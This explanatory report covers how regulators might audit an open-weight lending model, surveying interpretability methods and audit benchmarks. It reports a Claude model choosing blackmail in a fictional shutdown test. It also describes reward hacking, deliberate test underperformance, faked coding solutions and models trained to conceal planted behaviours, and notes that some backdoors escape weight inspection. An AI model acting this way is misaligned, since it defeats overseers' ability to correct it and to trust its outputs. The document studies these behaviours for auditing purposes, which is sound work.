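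Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in its alignment scores after fine-tuning. But their method had to learn from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so someone still had to fine-tune and test the model first.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An auditor might hope at least to rule out a trait by confirming that nothing in the data expresses it. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, shows that this can fail. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

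1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every continuation that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

In one test with a Qwen model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although no animal appeared in the training data.

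The effect depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. It weakened or vanished with very few or very many added weights, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model. It also largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions in testing differed from those in training. The lender could therefore reduce the risk by fine-tuning all the weights. If it used LoRA and added artificial loan applications written by its own model to the training set, those applications could pass on a trait even if a search for prejudiced wording found nothing.

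### A developer's experiments on its own recipe

Even developers who know how a model was trained may need experiments to explain what it does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Claude 4 sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test in which it faced shutdown. Anthropic had the weights, the data and the code, but its researchers still had several competing hypotheses about the cause and ran experiments to choose between them. They concluded that the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, had not prepared the model for situations in which it could act by using tools.

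To reduce misalignment on a test, researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted nearly the same temptation. The misalignment rate on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, so the better test score made the model look safer than it was.

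Another, very different dataset consisted of conversations in which the AI advised people about their dilemmas rather than facing its own. With 3 million tokens of these, the model did as well on the test as it had with about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and it did better in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several of their findings, and accept that this limits their ability to predict how the methods will behave in new settings. A regulator who received the full training recipe for either version would have had little basis for guessing which one would pass the audits.

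The lender could repeat the mistake Anthropic made in its first attempt. If the group comparison shows that the lender's model treats seasonal workers badly, the lender could add 500 corrected applications from seasonal workers to the training data and see the figure improve. It would then have to test the model on applications from other people with irregular incomes, such as freelancers, to find out whether it had fixed the fault or only improved the test result.

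### The comparison with medicines

If training and testing a model is the only way to find out what it does, perhaps regulators should require only testing. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument about medical AI in 2019. Doctors often rely on treatments that work for unknown reasons. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists explained how it relieves pain. London concluded that careful evidence of a system's accuracy should count for more than an explanation of how it works.

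Michael Hsu's *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* makes a related argument about banking. Hsu, who headed the OCC from 2021 to 2025, thinks regulators should focus on outcomes and on whether a bank can diagnose and fix a failure. He proposes dividing a task into a fixed series of small prompts whose outputs staff can check one by one. In a money-laundering inquiry, for instance, one prompt would summarise a transaction and another would mark each warning sign as true or false. When something goes wrong, a reviewer can find the faulty step and rewrite its prompt. The bank would then know where the model failed but not why, so it would have to test the new prompt to learn whether it helped.

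The comparison with medicines is useful for many purposes, and in some ways the lender is better placed than a doctor. A doctor can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at once, but the lender can run the same application with and without a change. It can also test thousands of cases without harming anyone.

But trial results carry over to new patients largely because human bodies work in similar ways, and physiologists know roughly which differences matter. If the kidneys clear a drug from the body, doctors can expect trouble in patients with kidney disease before any trial includes them. Nobody has comparable knowledge of language models. Differences between models can grow when conditions change, as D'Amour and colleagues found with ten models trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs. The models differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, but their performance varied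 more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two models' risk estimates were about equally reliable for each familiar camera but differed markedly in reliability on the new one. For a lender, a comparable change might be a recession or a new format for payslips.

A medicine also stays the same after approval, and its maker generally has to supply new evidence before changing the formula. The lender, however, may fine-tune its model twice a year and change the standing instructions in between. Small changes can matter a great deal. OpenAI used 120 examples of secure code to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. That is 0.3% of the number of applications in the lender's fine-tuning set, and an equally small set of bad examples might do harm. A regulator that wanted to approve models the way medicines are approved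 would therefore have to approve an exact file of weights together with its instructions, for a stated group of applicants, and require new tests after any change. Approving the training method wouldn't be enough, because a second run could produce a different model.

A refused loan applicant also has a right to know the reasons for the decision, while a patient usually has no right to know why a treatment failed in her case. A trial can't supply the applicant's reasons because it measures results across a group.

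### Which regulatory aims depend on the internal computation?

| What the regulator wants to know | Can tests of the outputs settle it? |
|---|---|
| How often the model makes serious errors on familiar kinds of cases | yes, within a margin of error |
| Whether approval rates differ between groups | yes, within a margin of error |
| Whether a given change would have led to approval | yes, by rerunning the application |
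| Which factors led to a refusal, with none left out | only in part |
| How the model will behave in conditions nobody has tested | no |
| Whether the weights contain a hidden trigger | no, unless a test happens to set it off |

Tests work well for claims about how often something happens in cases like those tested. For these claims, Hsu and London are right that a regulator needn't wait for anyone to understand the model. But no finite set of tests covers every input, so tests can't establish that something never happens or that nothing else affected a decision. Establishing those claims requires knowing the computation inside the model, which means studying its weights.

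The training recipe can suggest what to test, even though it doesn't show how the model works. If the published data contains very little Maltese, the lender should test Maltese payslips first. If the developer used another model's answers in post-training, an auditor can check whether both models make the same mistakes.

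## What can interpretability research establish about an open-weight model?

Interpretability researchers need a model's weights to study the computation it has learned. Anyone can study an open-weight model, but studying a closed one usually requires working for the developer or getting its permission. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that developers design the training process but rarely understand the mechanisms it produces. Current methods can test some specific claims about those mechanisms, such as whether a model's result depends on what it has inferred about an applicant's ethnicity, but they can't yet fully explain why the model refused an applicant.

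### Activations and linear probes

As the lender's model processes an application, each layer calculates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations differ from one application to the next, while the weights stay the same. If the model has 64 layers and each produces 5,120 numbers per token, an application of 1,000 tokens generates about 328 million activations. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can save any of the activations or change them partway through the calculation.

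A linear probe tests whether a particular fact can be read from the activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model represents that an applicant is self-employed. The auditor takes applications for which the answer is known, records the activations h at one layer, and fits a simple formula to them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here p is the estimated probability that the applicant is self-employed, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Only w and b change during fitting. The auditor then has to test the probe on applications not used in the fitting, because a probe with 5,120 weights can usually fit 2,000 applications perfectly even if the labels are random.

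Probes need little computing. Running all 40,000 of the lender's past applications through the model once would take about two chip-hours, or $4 at the price used earlier, though the labels are likely to cost more. A probe also needs little enough computing to run on every decision once the model is in use. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking while it is happening. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score on a task without doing it properly. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in that result.

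A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, which isn't surprising if it was in the application. The model may not use that information.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the auditor thought of looking for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to list what the activations represent without anyone deciding in advance. They learn a dictionary of directions, each of which is a particular combination of activations, and describe any list of activations as a sum of a few of them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define an SAE by two formulas:

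$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first takes the activations x and calculates how strongly each dictionary entry is present, with σ setting the weak ones to zero. The second adds up the remaining entries to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the W's and b's to reduce

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

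The first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the entries in use. A larger λ gives descriptions with fewer entries but more error. The published SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models have dictionaries of between about 16,000 and a million entries, and were trained with a target of 10 to 150 active entries at a time.

Researchers often call each entry a "feature". McDougall and colleagues call it a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept that the model is supposed to represent. The distinction matters to an auditor because a label such as "late payments" is a guess. A language model writes the label after comparing passages where the entry was active with passages where it wasn't. To check the label, the model then tries to sort a shuffled set of passages using only that label. A label can pass this test and still miss some of what the entry does.

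The reconstruction always leaves something out. Researchers can measure the loss by putting x̂ back into the model in place of x and checking how much worse the model predicts text. When OpenAI researchers did this with GPT-4 in 2024, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An auditor who used such an SAE to explain a loan decision would be describing a noticeably weaker model than the one being audited.

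Low error doesn't guarantee that the entries are the right ones either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. Three of the four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, and nobody has a list of their true features to compare with. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, and that small dictionaries miss some features that larger ones capture. If an auditor found no feature for ethnicity, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent ethnicity.

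In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in prompts of a different kind from the training examples. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which need much less compute. The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because of this result. SAEs may still be useful for suggesting what to look for. For an auditor who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a probe is usually the better tool.

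### Transcoders, attribution graphs and interventions

An SAE describes the activations at one point but not how the model got from one point to the next. Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Researchers train a transcoder to take an MLP's input and predict its output, again using only a few features at a time. With a transcoder for every layer, they can draw an attribution graph, which shows how features led to one predicted token:

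1. They run the prompt and record which features are active in each layer.
2. They hold the attention pattern fixed, which makes one feature's direct effect on a later one a simple product.
3. They calculate these effects all the way from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.
4. They delete the features and links that contribute little.
5. They label the features that remain and group similar ones.

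For two features at the same token, the direct effect in step 2 is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where a_s is how active the earlier feature is, d_s is the direction it adds to the activations, and e_t is the direction to which the later feature responds. If a_s is 4 and the product in brackets is 0.3, the earlier feature adds 1.2 to the later one's input.

A well-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Claude model first activated features for Texas, which then contributed to the answer "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

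Probes, SAEs and attribution graphs all produce hypotheses about what a model is doing. Researchers can test these hypotheses with an intervention, which changes the activations while the model runs to see whether the supposed cause has any effect. A careful researcher also makes random changes of the same size for comparison, since almost any large change will alter some outputs. The intervention can be very simple. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being tested, where simple steering (adding a fixed direction to the activations) worked better than more complex methods.

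Anthropic researchers wrote that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of those prompts were short, while a loan application runs to about 1,000 tokens. The graphs also treat attention patterns as given, so if a refusal depended on attention picking out a sentence about an applicant's illness, a graph could show how the model then used that information but not why attention picked it out.

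| Method | What a positive result shows | What it needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | a given fact can be read from the activations | labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | which learned features are active at one point | activations from a large amount of text, and labels for the features |
| Attribution graph | which features contributed to one predicted token | a transcoder for every layer |
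| Intervention | changing a feature changes the output | a feature or direction to change, and a random one for comparison |

### Which tools are public?

SAEs for a large model are expensive to train, so outsiders mostly use published ones. The largest set is Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, which covers every size of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters in total. Few auditors could repeat that work. The team released the set even though it had already made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

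The set includes SAEs for three places in every layer and a transcoder for every layer. Cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can contribute to several later layers, give simpler attribution graphs but exist only for the two smallest models. The licence lets anyone use and adapt the whole set. Programmers can load the files with the SAELens library, as Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face shows. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) page lets people explore features in a web browser.

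Goodfire has published SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. In May 2025, Anthropic's fellowship programme released an open library for drawing attribution graphs, with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as its first examples. Neuronpedia offers a circuit tracer on its website. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which translates the activations in a model's middle layers into words for the concepts they represent. They ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiments. The code is public, with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

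The lender's choice of base model therefore affects which tools it can use. Gemma 3 27B has ready-made SAEs and transcoders, but Google hasn't published its training data. Olmo 3 comes with its data and checkpoints, but Gemma Scope 2 won't work on it because the features are specific to Gemma's activations. Fine-tuning also changes the activations, but this is less of an obstacle because the lender could train existing SAEs a little further on its fine-tuned model. McDougall and colleagues did this to adapt the base versions' SAEs to the chat versions. Probes and interventions don't require published tools.

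### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such exercises from 2025. In Anthropic's exercise, three of four teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Those three teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. Internal access, training data or both evidently helped, but four teams are too few to show which mattered more. In the other exercise, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, but that doesn't mean internal access would have been enough.

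*AuditBench* itself is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as inventing citations, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one, which gave 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

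The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three used activations.

Tools that used activations helped in some conditions. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone. SAEs provided little overall benefit for any type of model, although they helped in particular cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one audit out of 16 with chat, eight with SAEs, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

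These results don't show that access to the weights is useless, because the best black-box tools require control over the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Many commercial APIs don't give users this control, but anyone who runs the weights has it. The exercise also didn't include the training data as a tool, and searching 40,000 documents that describe a behaviour would presumably have revealed that behaviour quickly.

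The agent caused some of the failures. In one case, SAEs identified features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which pointed towards the planted behaviour of faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and didn't find the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably use the same evidence better.

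Because the base model is public, an auditor of the lender's model could also run the same applications through the base and fine-tuned versions and compare the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an agent that made such comparisons inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that used only prompts. They caution that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, so faults from pretraining could be harder to find.

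### Testing for inferred ethnicity

A probe can help to catch ethnicity inferred from other details in the file, which the lender's earlier test of changed names and birthplaces would miss. The lender would need ethnicity labels, for example from applicants who agreed to state their ethnicity for testing, and would have to meet the legal conditions for using such data. Suppose half of these applicants belong to one group, and the probe classifies 88% of held-out applicants correctly, falling to 76% after the lender removes names and birthplaces from the files. Guessing would get 50%, so the activations must still contain information about ethnicity from elsewhere in the file.

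To test whether that information affects the result, the lender can give every applicant the same value along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w} - m)\,\hat{w}$$

Here ŵ is the probe's w scaled to length 1, and m is the average of h · ŵ over all applicants. The lender replaces h with h′ and lets the model finish its calculation. If this turns 40 of 1,000 refusals in the group into approvals, while the same change along random directions turns about six, the model's results probably depend on something along that direction.

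The direction that the intervention removes might not represent ethnicity alone. If members of the group tend to live in poorer districts, it may also reflect district, and the intervention would remove both. The lender could fit a second probe for district and check whether it still works after the intervention. Finding no effect would also be inconclusive, since later layers may recover the information from other tokens or from combinations of activations that a linear probe can't detect.

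Suppose a refused applicant's score rises from 0.41 to 0.44 when the lender makes the change, with the cutoff still at 0.5. The model probably lowered her score because of her ethnicity or something closely linked to it, which would be a serious finding for a regulator. But she would have been refused anyway, and the intervention doesn't reveal the other reasons. To find those, the lender would have to go back to rerunning altered applications, or test many more directions without knowing when the list was complete.

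Overseers would like to ask such questions more directly. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) gives the example of whether a model treats users differently once it has inferred something about their identity. He proposes training an AI system on a large collection of experiments on one model, so that the system can answer questions about that model in ordinary language. As of July 2026, this was a research plan at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory.

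### Will interpretability become audit evidence?

Optimists want a full view of what happens inside a model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared this to a highly accurate MRI scan and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him researchers were on the right track. In November 2026, two groups argued that the task may be easier than most of the field had assumed. Researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons, the basic units of an MLP, seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds instead that neurons are predictable and that a short description can capture what each one does.

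Cammarata makes the broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model. He reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a model with the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the architecture. He calls his view a working hypothesis. Both he and Tigges work for Goodfire. If he is right, auditors could examine Olmo 3 without first training an SAE for it, but they would still have to work out how all the neurons combine to produce a refusal.

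In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. An auditor could make the same comparison for the lender's model.

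The more pressing argument for interpretability is that the alternatives are getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves auditors less to read. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate what caused incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

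The same update can be read as evidence for the sceptics. Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but has moved substantially towards work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes its move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on which it can measure progress. A complete account of how a model works is no longer the main goal of two of the leading teams, so a regulator shouldn't expect one from a lender. Theoretical results also show that some faults, including certain deliberately planted backdoors, can be practically impossible to find by inspecting a model's weights.

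A regulator rarely needs a complete account of how a model works to accept a piece of evidence about it. Laboratories accept a blood test without a full theory of the body because they know how often it is wrong. Most interpretability methods lack such error rates. An auditor would need to know both how often a method finds faults and how often it raises false alarms. *AuditBench* measures the share of planted faults found, but it can't measure the rate of false alarms because every model in it had a planted fault and the auditing agent could make ten guesses.

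Suppose that one lending model in ten has a hidden fault. An audit finds 58% of these faults, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound models, which is an invented figure. The chance that a model has a fault even though the audit found nothing is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 4.7\%$$

The audit has roughly halved the 10% risk. If it found only 22.2% of faults, the average across tools for the hardest models in *AuditBench*, the remaining risk would be 8.3%. To get the risk below 1%, an audit would have to find more than 91% of faults. If the first audit reported a fault, the report would be correct only 56% of the time, so the auditor would have to confirm it by testing the model's outputs.

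The lender's auditor could measure these error rates by having someone else fine-tune 90 copies of the base model on the lender's applications, planting a fault in 30 of them, such as a penalty for one ethnic group. At $32 a run, the computing would cost about $2,900. The auditor would fix the method in advance and then examine the copies without knowing which ones had faults. If the auditor found all 30 faults, they could be 95% confident that the method misses no more than about 10% of such faults. If they flagged none of the 60 sound copies, they could be equally confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 5%.

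These rates would apply only to faults like the planted ones. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending only on how the researchers had trained the model to show the behaviour and to conceal it. The auditor should therefore plant faults in several ways and report the results for each. If nobody planted a particular kind of fault, a regulator should give little weight to the audit's failure to find one.
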